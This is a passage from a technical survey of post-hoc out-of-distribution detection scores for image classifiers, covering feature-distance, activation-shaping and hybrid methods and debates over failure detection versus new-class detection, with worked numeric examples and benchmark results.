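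The converse does not follow, because other feature distributions also lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning images to the nearest class mean by this distance was about as accurate as using the softmax, which Salehi and colleagues take as support for the assumption. But accuracy on familiar images only shows that the nearest mean is usually the right one. OOD detection depends on how quickly the density falls away from that mean, which accuracy does not measure.

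Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, formally tested whether each class's features were normally distributed and found that none were. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject normality even when the departure is slight, so this result alone does not make a distance that assumes normality useless.

Estimating the covariance matrix is a more practical problem. ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 training images per class, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse, so each class cannot have its own matrix without further adjustments. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives this shortage of examples as the reason for sharing one matrix across classes. Even with a shared matrix, the training images may barely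 vary in some directions. If the estimated variance in one such direction is 0.0001, a deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to the squared distance, so a small error in the estimate can dominate the distance.

Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as OOD data. Their basic distance score had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP. It reached 99.1% after they slightly altered each input and added distances from earlier layers, with weights fitted on validation data. The distance score did much worse on ImageNet-1K, where Huang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 62.0%, against 79.3% for MSP. On plants and animals its AUROC was 46.3%, which is below chance, yet on textures its FPR95 of 52.2% was the lowest of the scores they compared. Huang and colleagues suggest that Gaussian estimates become less workable with a thousand classes.

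Two corrections to the Mahalanobis score keep its basic idea. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, so directions in which all the images vary count for less. The other correction scales each image's features to unit length before fitting the Gaussians. A shared Gaussian fits features badly when their lengths vary widely within a class, and scaling removes that variation. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) cites earlier work in which scaling made the score more reliable across networks.

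### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing an image with individual training images instead of class means. They scale all feature vectors to unit length, store the training vectors, and measure the Euclidean distance from a new image's vector to each stored one. The score is the negative distance to the k-th closest, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. If the fiftieth neighbour is close, many training images are nearby, so the distance acts as a rough estimate of density.

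Scaling features to unit length can make an out-of-distribution input indistinguishable from a training input. In the toy network with cats, trucks and airplanes, the features were (2, 0) for the cat, (1.5, 0) for the dog and (0.5, 0.5) for the mountain. After scaling, the cat and the dog are both at (1, 0), and the mountain is at (0.71, 0.71), a distance of 0.77 from them. If the training cats' scaled features lie close to (1, 0), the score rejects the mountain but cannot reject the dog. Mahalanobis distance on the original features might catch the dog, provided the cats' features varied little in length.

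Nearest-neighbour distance ignores the shape of the distribution, but on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 it had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance, 38.0% for energy and 57.7% for MSP. Its advantage over Mahalanobis distance came entirely from two sets of scenes. Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR95 on the other three OOD sets, and it accepted only 9.2% of house-number images as in-distribution, compared with 28.0% for nearest neighbours.

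The method still requires familiar images to sit closer together than unfamiliar ones. Sun and colleagues found that plain nearest-neighbour distance worked poorly on an ordinary classifier's features, and they attribute the success of their own version to scaling and compact classes. High-dimensional features can also produce hubs, a few training points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. An unfamiliar image close to a hub looks familiar. Leaving out some of the stored training images can also change the distances.

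Pasarkar and Dieng's own score measures how much a new image would increase the diversity of a class, using a formula based on the similarities between features. It needs neither the Gaussian nor the search through stored images. They keep only one main direction per class, so the score depends mostly on how well the image's features line up with the main directions of its most likely classes. This makes the score fast to compute, but it assumes that one direction describes a class well.

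### Capping, pruning and scaling activations

Another family changes the features, often called activations, and then recomputes the logits, usually to obtain an energy score. *ReAct* (2021) caps activations at a threshold, such as the 90th percentile on ID data, which would change only the largest tenth of those activations. The reasoning is that OOD images often trigger a few abnormally large activations, which inflate the logits.

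*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced ASH, which sets most of an image's activations to zero. Its threshold is a percentile of that image's own activations, so it needs no training data. The version known as ASH-P stops there. ASH-S also multiplies the surviving activations by e^r, where

$$r = \frac{Q}{Q_p} = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the activations above the threshold}}$$

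SCALE, from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), multiplies all of an image's activations by e^r and removes none. This factor is larger when the largest activations make up a smaller share of the image's total. Using the same factor for every image would not change how the maximum logit ranks them (ignoring the last layer's biases), so SCALE can improve that score only if familiar images tend to get larger factors.

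Suppose two images have four activations each, and the logit of interest for each image is the sum of its activations. The ReAct threshold is 3, and ASH and SCALE use the top half of the activations.

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 6, 2, 1, 1 |
| Unmodified logit | 10 | 10 |
| ReAct | 10 | 7 |
| ASH-P | 6 | 8 |
| ASH-S | 31.8 | 27.9 |
| SCALE | 52.9 | 34.9 |

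For the familiar image, r is 10/6 and e^r is 5.29, while for the unfamiliar one, r is 10/8 and e^r is 3.49. The unmodified logit cannot separate the images. ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE rank the familiar image higher, and pruning alone ranks it lower. If familiar images had the uneven pattern and unfamiliar ones the even pattern, all four rankings would reverse.

Both patterns occur in real networks. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) compares average activations sorted by size. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, OOD images had larger top activations than familiar images. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, OOD images had smaller top activations and larger low ones. SCALE raised the energy score's average AUROC from 84.0% to 90.4% on the ResNet-50 but lowered it from 90.0% to 85.2% on the ResNet-18.

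SCALE's theoretical argument models activations as a Gaussian with negative values set to zero, and requires their mean-to-standard-deviation ratio to be higher for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones. Guglielmo and Masana found that this condition failed in three of the four standard OpenOOD set-ups. In those three, pruning separated the two groups of images better than scaling did over a wide range of thresholds.

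Changing activations can also change the predicted class. The SCALE paper criticizes methods that cap or prune activations for this. Its own method multiplies every activation by the same positive number, which largely preserves the order of the logits. With any of these methods, a system can avoid the problem by predicting the class from the original activations and using the modified ones only for the score.

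### Negative activations and Ranked Activation Shift

The scaling factor makes sense only if activations cannot be negative. This is true of networks that pass their last features through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum of the largest activations is then at most the total, so r is at least 1. Many newer networks have no ReLU at that point. Suppose an image has activations (3, 1, −1, −1), again with the top half above the threshold. The total is 2 and the sum above the threshold is 4, so r is 0.5 and the factor is 1.65. For a second image with activations (3, 1, −4, −4), r is −1 and the factor is 0.37. SCALE therefore magnifies the first image's activations and shrinks the second's, even though their largest activations are the same.

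On ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with negative activations, Guglielmo and Masana measured an average AUROC of 59.4% for the plain energy score and 26.9% for ASH-S. The ASH-S result is far below chance, so ASH-S mostly ranked OOD images above familiar ones. Guglielmo and Masana attribute such failures to the ratio r, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because ASH-P has no scaling factor and did even worse, at 16.9%, while SCALE, which has one, reached 65.2%. Pruning is also a problem in these networks, because pruning by percentile removes negative activations first, and a large negative activation can affect the logits as much as a large positive one.

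Ranked Activation Shift keeps the order of an image's activations but discards their sizes. It first sorts the activations of each training image and averages them across images at each rank to get a reference profile. For a new image, it replaces each activation with the reference value of the same rank. With a reference profile of (5, 3, 1, −1), activations of (0.5, 9, −2, 2) become (1, 5, −1, 3). The method then recomputes the logits and the energy score. It uses no ratio or threshold, and it works with negative activations.

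Afterwards, every image has the same set of feature values in a different order. All images then have the same L1 norm, so the method discards the information that GradNorm takes from the features. It assumes that which features are strongest is a better sign of familiarity than how strong they are.

On ConvNeXt-B, the shift raised AUROC from 59.4% to 84.9%. It had the highest AUROC in five of eight combinations of network and training set, while ASH-S, SCALE and ReAct each led in one. The other methods had the advantage of settings tuned on held-out OOD images.

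Its gains came mainly from making scores less variable, which reduced the overlap between ID and OOD images. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the standard deviation of the energy fell from 4.4 to 3.1 for ID images and from 2.5 to 1.9 for OOD images, while the gap between their average energies shrank slightly, from 4.9 to 4.4.

Discarding activation sizes hurt detection in some cases. Images of house numbers produced weak activations in the CIFAR-10 network and therefore had low energy scores. Raising those activations to the reference profile increased their average energy score from 5.8 to 6.8 and cut AUROC by three points. Lowering activations above the profile without raising those below it improved average AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 for the full method.

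### Residuals and neighbours combined with logits

In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed a hybrid score because some OOD images stand out only in the features and others only in the logits. Their method, virtual-logit matching, adds a virtual class for OOD images and gives it a logit.

The method in *In or Out?* shifts the origin of the features to account for the last layer's bias terms, then finds the D directions in which the training features are largest. These directions span the principal subspace, where familiar features are supposed to lie. A new image's residual is the part of its features outside that subspace. Its virtual logit is the residual's length times a constant α, chosen so that the average virtual logit on the training set equals the average of each image's largest real logit. The method appends the virtual logit to the real ones and applies the softmax. The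 probability of the virtual class measures how unfamiliar the image is.

Write v for the virtual logit and E for the energy score of the original logits. The virtual class then has probability e^v/(e^v + e^E), which rises with v − E. With the sign reversed so that a higher score means more familiar, ViM gives the same ranking as

$$\text{ViM} = E - \alpha \times \text{length of the residual}$$

If the training images have an average largest logit of 10 and an average residual length of 2, α is 5. Two images that both have an energy of 10.3, but residual lengths of 2 and 4, then score 0.3 and −9.7. The energy score alone would rank them equally.

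ViM assumes that familiar features lie near a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full feature space. If they fill the whole space, familiar images will also have large residuals. If a new class uses the same combinations of features as the training classes, its residual may be small. The constant α equalises the two parts' averages on the training set, but it does not ensure that they are equally reliable.

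NNGuide, from *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), multiplies a base score, such as energy, by the average similarity between the image and its k nearest training images. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. Before choosing the neighbours, the method multiplies each similarity by the training image's own base score, so training images the classifier is confident about count for more. An image with a high energy score can therefore still get a low NNGuide score if its features aren't similar to those of any training image the classifier is confident about.

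The product requires a nonnegative base score, and its ranking depends on where that score's zero lies. Suppose one image has an energy of 10 and a guidance term of 0.9, and another has 14 and 0.7. Their products are 9.0 and 9.8. Adding 10 to every logit raises the energies to 20 and 24. If the guidance terms stay fixed, the products become 18.0 and 16.8, which reverses the order. Ordinary training keeps the average logit nearly constant, which limits this problem within one network, but the balance between the two factors can still differ between networks.

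Both factors can also fail on the same images, since both depend on the full feature vector. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) measured a correlation of 0.75 between NNGuide's energy and neighbour signals for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, so the neighbour signal was largely redundant with the energy score.

### CORE and the remainder of the features

CORE tries to obtain a second signal that overlaps less with the first. It splits the features h into a part along the weight vector w of the predicted class and a remainder at right angles to it:

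$$h_{\parallel} = \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad h_{\perp} = h - h_{\parallel}$$

The predicted class's logit depends only on the first part. Yang and colleagues found that the remainders of familiar images in the same class tend to point in a common direction, and that the remainders of OOD images assigned to that class align with it less. They estimate this direction by averaging the remainders of each class's training images. A new image's membership score is the cosine similarity between its remainder and the average remainder for its predicted class.

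For example, suppose the weights are (1, 0, 0) for cat and (0, −1, −1) for truck, and two images have features (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1). Both images have logits of 4 and −1, so their MSP, maximum logit and energy scores are the same. Their feature norms are equal, so their GradNorm scores are the same too. Their remainders are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the training cats' remainders point along (0, 1, 0), the membership scores are 1 and 0, which separates the two images.

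The energy score and the cosine have different scales, so CORE standardizes each one before adding them, using its mean and standard deviation on the training images. With a mean cosine of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the two images get membership scores of +2 and −3. Their energy contributions are equal, so the first image's total score is five points higher.

Energy worked better on some networks and membership on others. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, energy alone had an average AUROC of 80.3%, membership alone 75.3% and their sum 82.1%. On a Swin transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, energy had 84.0%, membership 88.2% and their sum 90.7%. The sum beat both parts in all five settings that Yang and colleagues tested, and it had the highest overall average of the 17 scores they compared.

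The predicted class's logit ignores the remainder, but the other classes' logits generally do not, and the energy score includes every class's logit. Their description of the remainder as what the classifier discards is therefore only partly true. Two parts of a vector can also be at right angles without being statistically independent. The measured correlation between the two signals was 0.30 in one test and 0.40 in another, compared with 0.75 for NNGuide.

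Low correlation between the combined scores is not sufficient either. ComboOOD adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. Their correlation was −0.06 in the first of these tests, but only because the Mahalanobis score performed at chance and contributed noise.

CORE depends on each class having a distinctive remainder. The average cosine was higher for familiar than for OOD images by 0.27 on one transformer and 0.33 on another, but by less than 0.09 on the three convolutional networks. If training made every image's features line up perfectly with its class weight, there would be no remainder. A new class can also share a training class's remainder. Yang and colleagues report this for CIFAR-10 images given to a CIFAR-100 classifier, where CORE's AUROC was about two points lower than NNGuide's.

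## Deciding which inputs should be rejected

A benchmark has to specify which images a good score should rank lowest. In many benchmarks, these are all the images of new classes, while in others they are all the images that the classifier gets wrong, for whatever reason. This choice strongly affects MSP, which tends to do better relative to other scores in the second kind of test.

### Five inputs and two tasks

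New-class detection means rejecting images of unseen classes and accepting everything else. Failure detection means rejecting every image the classifier mislabels. Five images given to a CIFAR-10 classifier show where the two tasks differ.

| Input | Example | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, correct label | Photograph of a dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Accept |
| ID, wrong label | Photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" | Accept | Reject |
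| Covariate shift, correct label | Sketch of a dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Accept |
| Covariate shift, wrong label | Sketch of a dog, labelled "horse" | Accept | Reject |
| New class | Photograph of an apple, labelled "frog" | Reject | Reject |

New-class detection and failure detection conflict on the two dogs that the classifier mislabels. In new-class detection, the right decision depends only on the image, so it is the same for every classifier trained on these ten classes. In failure detection, it also depends on the classifier, so the system should accept the second sketch if a better network labels it "dog".

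Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most work on OOD detection measures a different task from the one it claims to pursue. Papers typically begin with the danger of a classifier failing silently in medicine or driving, but then test whether a score can tell new classes from old ones. In such a test, a score gets credit for accepting an image from an old class even when the classifier mislabels it.

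Failure detection also avoids having to decide which changed images count as out-of-distribution. In an example from Jaeger and colleagues, a classifier that separates apes from bears receives an image of an ape from a breed missing from the training set. People can disagree about whether this image is out-of-distribution, but it is clear whether the classifier called it an ape.

Other researchers have proposed the same rule under different names. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, would reject an image whenever the classifier's label differs from the human annotators' label. Averly and Chao (2023) call their version model-specific OOD detection. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, describe it as accepting every ID or covariate-shifted image that the model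 classifies correctly and rejecting all others, including every image from a new class. Both proposals match the failure-detection column of the table.

### Chow's rule

We have reason to expect MSP to do well at failure detection. Suppose the softmax gave the true probability p_k of each class k for every image. Labelling an image with class k would then be wrong with probability 1 − p_k. The best label would be the most probable class, which would be wrong with probability 1 − MSP.

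Suppose the system may accept only half of the images. It makes the fewest errors, on average, by accepting the half with the highest MSP. If it accepted an image with a 30% chance of error and rejected one with a 10% chance, swapping the two would reduce the expected number of errors by 0.2. The same reasoning applies to any share of images.

This is known as Chow's rule, after Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. It also gives a threshold when the losses from errors and rejections are known. If an error has a loss of 1 and sending the image to a person has a loss of 0.1, the system should reject the image when the chance of error is above 10%, so when MSP is below 0.9.

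The maximum logit and the energy score can break this rule. In the earlier three-class example, they would accept image A before image B, although A had an MSP of 0.731 and B had an MSP of 0.995. If those probabilities are correct, the classifier is wrong about 27% of images like A and only 0.5% of images like B.

Real networks' confidence scores are not true probabilities and are often too high, but Chow's rule only needs them to rank inputs in the right order. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, showed this with two simulated classifiers that made identical predictions on 10,000 cases. One gave its true chance of being correct as its confidence, and the other gave the same numbers rescaled to lie between 0.9 and 1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second, yet both separated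 correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 82%, so this kind of overconfidence only changes where the threshold should go.

The expected value of the usual training loss is also lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities for images like those in the training set. The loss does not determine what the network outputs for other images, such as a heavily blurred dog or an apple.

### The density ratio for new classes

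For a photograph of an apple, every label is wrong, so the chance of error is 1 whatever the softmax output. If a system receives both old and new classes, its chance of being right about image x is therefore the probability that x belongs to a training class, multiplied by MSP. Write p_in(x) and p_out(x) for the densities of ID and new-class images, and r for the number of new-class images the system receives per ID image. Bayes' rule then gives

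$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \frac{\text{MSP}(x)}{1 + r\,\dfrac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}}$$

assuming again that the softmax gives true probabilities among the training classes. The best ranking for failure detection uses both MSP and the density ratio. For new-class detection, the best ranking uses the density ratio alone.

The table shows two invented images and their chances of being correctly labelled when new classes make up 2% or 20% of all inputs.

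| | MSP | p_out / p_in | Correct, 2% new classes | Correct, 20% new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.95 | 1 | 0.931 | 0.760 |
| Second image | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.799 | 0.790 |

When new classes are rare, the system should accept the first image before the second, as MSP would, but the order reverses when they are common. So even for failure detection, MSP is close to the best possible score only if new classes are rare or MSP happens to be low on them.

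The class probabilities do not always determine the density ratio. If every training class has a density 100 times lower at one image than at another, the factor of 100 cancels and the two images have the same class probabilities, but p_in is 100 times lower at the first.

Knowing p_in exactly would not be enough either, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. The ID and OOD data follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. Ranking points by their true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it ranks points at −2 and 2 equally, although OOD points are much more likely to be near 2. Treating points further left as more likely to be ID gives 92.1%. A model that placed the ID data far to the left of zero would produce this second ranking, although it would describe the ID data poorly. If the OOD data were centred on −2 instead,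 the same model would do worse than chance. The best score for detecting new classes therefore depends on which new classes arrive.

### How misclassified images affect AUROC

New-class AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random new-class image. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the ID image in such a pair is correctly classified with probability a and misclassified with probability 1 − a. The AUROC therefore splits into two parts:

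$$\text{AUROC} = a \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first part compares only the correctly classified ID images with new-class images, and the second compares only the misclassified ones. Here is how two invented scores might do on a classifier with 80% accuracy.

| | Correct ID against new classes | Wrong ID against new classes | New-class AUROC |
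|---|---|---|---|
| Score P | 88% | 45% | 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 45 = 79.4% |
| Score Q | 86% | 58% | 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 58 = 80.4% |

Q wins by one point, although P is better at separating the images the system should accept from the new classes. Q leads because it gives higher scores to images the classifier got wrong. This doesn't help with failure detection, since the system should reject those images as well as the new-class ones. A score like MSP, which tends to be low when the label is doubtful, can lose a new-class comparison for this reason.

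The second part counts for more when accuracy is low. It makes up a twentieth of the total at 95% accuracy and a fifth at 80%.

The effect on FPR95 can be larger. A classifier with 80% accuracy misclassifies 20 of every 100 ID images, but FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts 95 of them. Even a perfect failure detector, which scores every misclassified image below every correctly classified one, must therefore accept 15 of the 20 errors. It also accepts any new-class image that scores higher than the lowest-scoring of those 15.

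Zhu and colleagues measured this effect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, averaging over four sets of new classes. MSP's FPR95 was 27.5 percentage points worse than GradNorm's when they counted all validation images as ID, but 16.6 points better when they counted only the correctly classified ones. They used the same network, scores and new-class images in both comparisons.

### AURC and AUGRC

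In failure detection, AUROC is the probability that a correctly classified image scores higher than a misclassified one. Two other measures track the errors that remain as the system rejects more inputs. Computing either one starts with sorting the images from highest to lowest score and accepting them one at a time.

At each step, the risk is the share of accepted images that the model labelled incorrectly, and the coverage is the share of all images accepted so far. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all steps. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) instead averages the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all images, accepted or not. Lower is better for both.

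Suppose a classifier labels three images correctly and two wrongly, and three scores put them in different orders.

| Order, highest score first | AURC | AUGRC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, correct, wrong, correct, wrong | 19.7% | 16% | 83.3% |
| correct, wrong, correct, wrong, correct | 34.7% | 24% | 50% |
| wrong, correct, correct, correct, wrong | 49.7% | 24% | 50% |

In the first order, the risks after accepting one to five images are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so their average, the AURC, is 19.7%. Dividing the accepted errors by five at every step instead gives 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, so the AUGRC is 16%. The second and third orders tie on AUGRC and failure AUROC, but the third has a much worse AURC because its first image is an error, which makes the risk at that step 100%. A few confident errors can therefore dominate AURC, which may be what a user wants if the system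 will accept only its most confident predictions.

AUGRC is closely related to failure AUROC. With accuracy a, and enough images that single ones do not matter,

$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Post-hoc scores on one frozen classifier share the same a, so AUGRC and failure AUROC always rank them in the same order, while AURC can rank them differently.

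Researchers disagree over which measure to use. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better, because some methods also change how accurate the classifier is, and users care about the errors that get through. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, a small extra network that estimates the probability of the correct class, had a better failure AUROC than the softmax averaged over several random versions of the network. But averaging had also made the network more accurate, and its AURC was better, at 6.7% against ConfidNet's 7.3%. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid risk-coverage curves because they mix the quality of the score with the accuracy of the classifier. The disagreement matters much less for post-hoc scores, because they all use the same classifier, so its accuracy doesn't vary between them.

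### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to test failure detection under many kinds of change. It has six training sets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and images of human tissue. They tested small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The changed images either had corruptions such as blur or belonged to subclasses missing from training. The new classes came from other datasets or were held out of training.

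The table gives AURC in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-100. For the subclass row, the networks learned groups of classes with one class from each group left out.

| Test images | Convolutional: MSP | Convolutional: maximum logit | Transformer: MSP | Transformer: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.0 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Unseen subclasses | 23.0 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted | 28.9 | 31.2 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
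| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes: house numbers | 53.3 | 54.4 | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| New classes: Tiny ImageNet | 32.1 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 22.2 |

MSP does better in every row where the images belong to a training class. The result varies when the images come from new classes. MSP is five points worse than the maximum logit on Tiny ImageNet, and worse than Mahalanobis distance on two of the three new-class sets. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit was 0.5 to 0.8 points better than MSP on all three sets of new classes from other datasets.

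Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified ID images from the new-class tests, so those images cannot explain these losses. The tests compared only correctly classified images with new classes, which is the first part of the decomposition. On these networks, the size of the logits or the distance in feature space evidently carried information about new classes that MSP lacked.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, but their evidence covers two such baselines. One is ordinary MSP, computed in 64-bit precision to avoid rounding errors. The other averages the softmax over 50 passes through the network, each with some units randomly switched off, which takes far more computation.

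Neither baseline was reliably better. Averaging lowered the convolutional network's AURC from 6.2% to 5.3% on unchanged wildlife photographs, but raised the transformer's AURC from 6.3% to 30.4% on tissue images with a subclass shift.

There were also exceptions to the conclusion. On unchanged tissue images, a method that trains the network to abstain had a lower AURC (0.4%) than MSP (1.0%) or the averaged softmax (0.7%). With the subclass shift, its AURC was higher than MSP's (21.8% versus 14.3%). FD-Shifts did not include the energy score or GradNorm, so its results don't show how MSP compares with either.

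### Nine scores on ImageNet classifiers

Zhu and colleagues compared nine post-hoc scores on 45 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, using eight test sets. Four contained ImageNet's own classes: the validation set, a newly collected version of it, a corrupted version, and a set of drawings and other renditions. The other four contained new classes, with one set of textures, one of plants and animals, and two of scenes.

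Their measure is the detection error rate (DER), the share of images that the system either rejects despite classifying them correctly or accepts when it should reject them. DER99 and DER95 use thresholds that accept 99% and 95% of the correctly classified training images, respectively.

On the ResNet-50, MSP had the lowest average DER99. Splitting the average by type of test set shows which types gave MSP its lead over ReAct.

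| Average over | DER99: MSP | DER99: ReAct | DER95: MSP | DER95: ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets of ImageNet classes | 25.0% | 30.8% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Four sets of new classes | 38.2% | 38.7% | 20.3% | 15.5% |
| All eight sets | 31.6% | 34.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |

With the more lenient threshold, the two scores are almost equal on new classes, and MSP does better on familiar ones. ReAct does better overall with the stricter threshold because it rejects many more inputs from new classes. The overall figures also depend on the new-class sets having half the weight. For a system that rarely receives inputs from new classes, MSP would be the better choice at either threshold.

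In Zhu and colleagues' results, MSP had the best (lowest) DER99 on three of eight networks, all convolutional (ResNet-50, VGG19 and MobileNetV2). On Swin-B, a transformer, its DER99 was 25.9%, nearly the same as ViM's 25.7%. MSP's DER99 was 4.9 points higher than ViM's on SENet154, 2.6 points higher than the energy score's on ViT-B/16, and 8.8 points higher than Mahalanobis distance's on another network. This last gap is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that MSP is only slightly worse when it isn't best.

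Other scores had much worse failures than MSP. ViM's average DER99 was 68.3% on VGG19, and the nearest-neighbour score's was 69.2% on ResNet-50, both more than twice MSP's. Over the eight networks, the average was 31.5% for MSP, 36.6% for ReAct, 39.1% for ViM and 40.4% for energy. KL matching, which also uses only softmax probabilities, averaged 31.6% and was never more than 6.7 points behind the best score. The advantage therefore seems to come from the softmax probabilities more than from MSP in particular.

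### Real cameras and medical images

Researchers usually use software to add corruptions such as blur and noise to images. Baek and colleagues instead wanted changes that arise when a camera takes the picture. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 images from Tiny ImageNet on a screen and photographed them with lamps on or off and with many settings for sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting 202,000 photographs form the ImageNet-ES dataset.

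They then applied Averly and Chao's rule to MSP, ODIN, ReAct, ASH and ViM on an EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. The test photographs covered 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings. The network's accuracy was 58% on these photographs, compared with 88% on the original images, so there were many errors to detect.

MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently did better than ASH and ViM on the F1 score, which measures decisions at a single threshold. Average MSP and ODIN scores also rose fairly steadily with accuracy across camera settings. ViM's scores rose sharply as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many photographs that the network could not recognise. On five datasets of new classes, however, ViM did best. Baek and colleagues conclude that recent progress may have favoured new classes at the expense of changed images, and that no method they tested did well on both.

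As Baek and colleagues acknowledge, ImageNet-ES consists of photographs of a screen. Lamps do not light an object on a screen as they would a real one. The main detection results also come from only one network. Still, as in FD-Shifts, MSP is stronger on changed images of familiar classes than on new classes.

Bernhardt and colleagues compared how well nine confidence scores detect ordinary classification errors, without any deliberate shift in the data. They used six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans, photographs of retinas and microscope images of kidney cells. No score consistently beat the softmax baseline, and this held when they repeated the tests on two other network types with the methods that need less computation. Ensembles of several networks, which were among the methods tested, classified images more accurately but did not consistently make the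 remaining errors easier to find.

TrustScore compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. It did well on some datasets but clearly worse than the baseline on kidney cells and chest X-rays. The classes in those two datasets overlapped more in feature space, which would be expected to make a score based on distances between classes less reliable.

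Bernhardt and colleagues did not test the maximum logit, energy or GradNorm, so these results are weak evidence about those scores. Their baseline also differs slightly from MSP on the chest X-rays and retinal images. For these yes-or-no tasks, they set the decision threshold to limit false alarms instead of choosing the more probable answer, so the probability of the chosen label could be below one half.

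The baseline is hard to beat, but that does not make it good enough for a clinic. It separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC above 75% on every dataset. But at a threshold that sent 20% of the correct predictions to a doctor, the system still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

### When new classes are the target

New-class detection can still be a valid goal, for example when there is no classification task and a system has to find unusual items in unlabelled data. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an outlier label is appropriate in that case.

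Out-of-distribution scores can also help collect data on new categories. Suppose ecologists run a classifier on 1,000 photographs from automatic cameras. It misclassifies 150 pictures of known species, and another 20 pictures show species it has never seen. A perfect failure detector would send all 170 to a person, but fewer than one in eight would show a new species. If the aim is to find new species, reviewing the other 150 wastes time. The usual AUROC suits this aim because it penalises a score that rates those 150 as more out-of-distribution than the new species.

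Failure detection also treats all errors equally. Confusing two dog breeds counts the same as calling an apple a frog, although the remedies may differ. More training photographs might teach the classifier to distinguish the breeds, but the classifier cannot label an apple correctly until someone adds an apple class.

### Whether existing scores answer either question

Li and colleagues make a more basic objection, that existing scores measure the wrong things. A score based on logits measures the classifier's uncertainty about which of its labels applies. A score based on features measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scores will fix this.

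Familiar images can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network splits its probability among them. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of about 60%. New classes can also produce confident predictions. On striped textures, the same kind of score did about as well as guessing. Across several OOD sets and 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, logit-based scores had an average FPR95 above 60%.

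Distances in feature space have a similar weakness. For the network trained on cats, trucks and airplanes, Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from those classes with an AUROC of 53.7%. To test how much of this weakness comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do. The classifier still could not fully separate the harder OOD sets from ImageNet. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would find.

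They also looked for the directions in feature space that best separated the two groups. Keeping only these directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. As in the one-dimensional example, the best score depends on what the OOD data look like.

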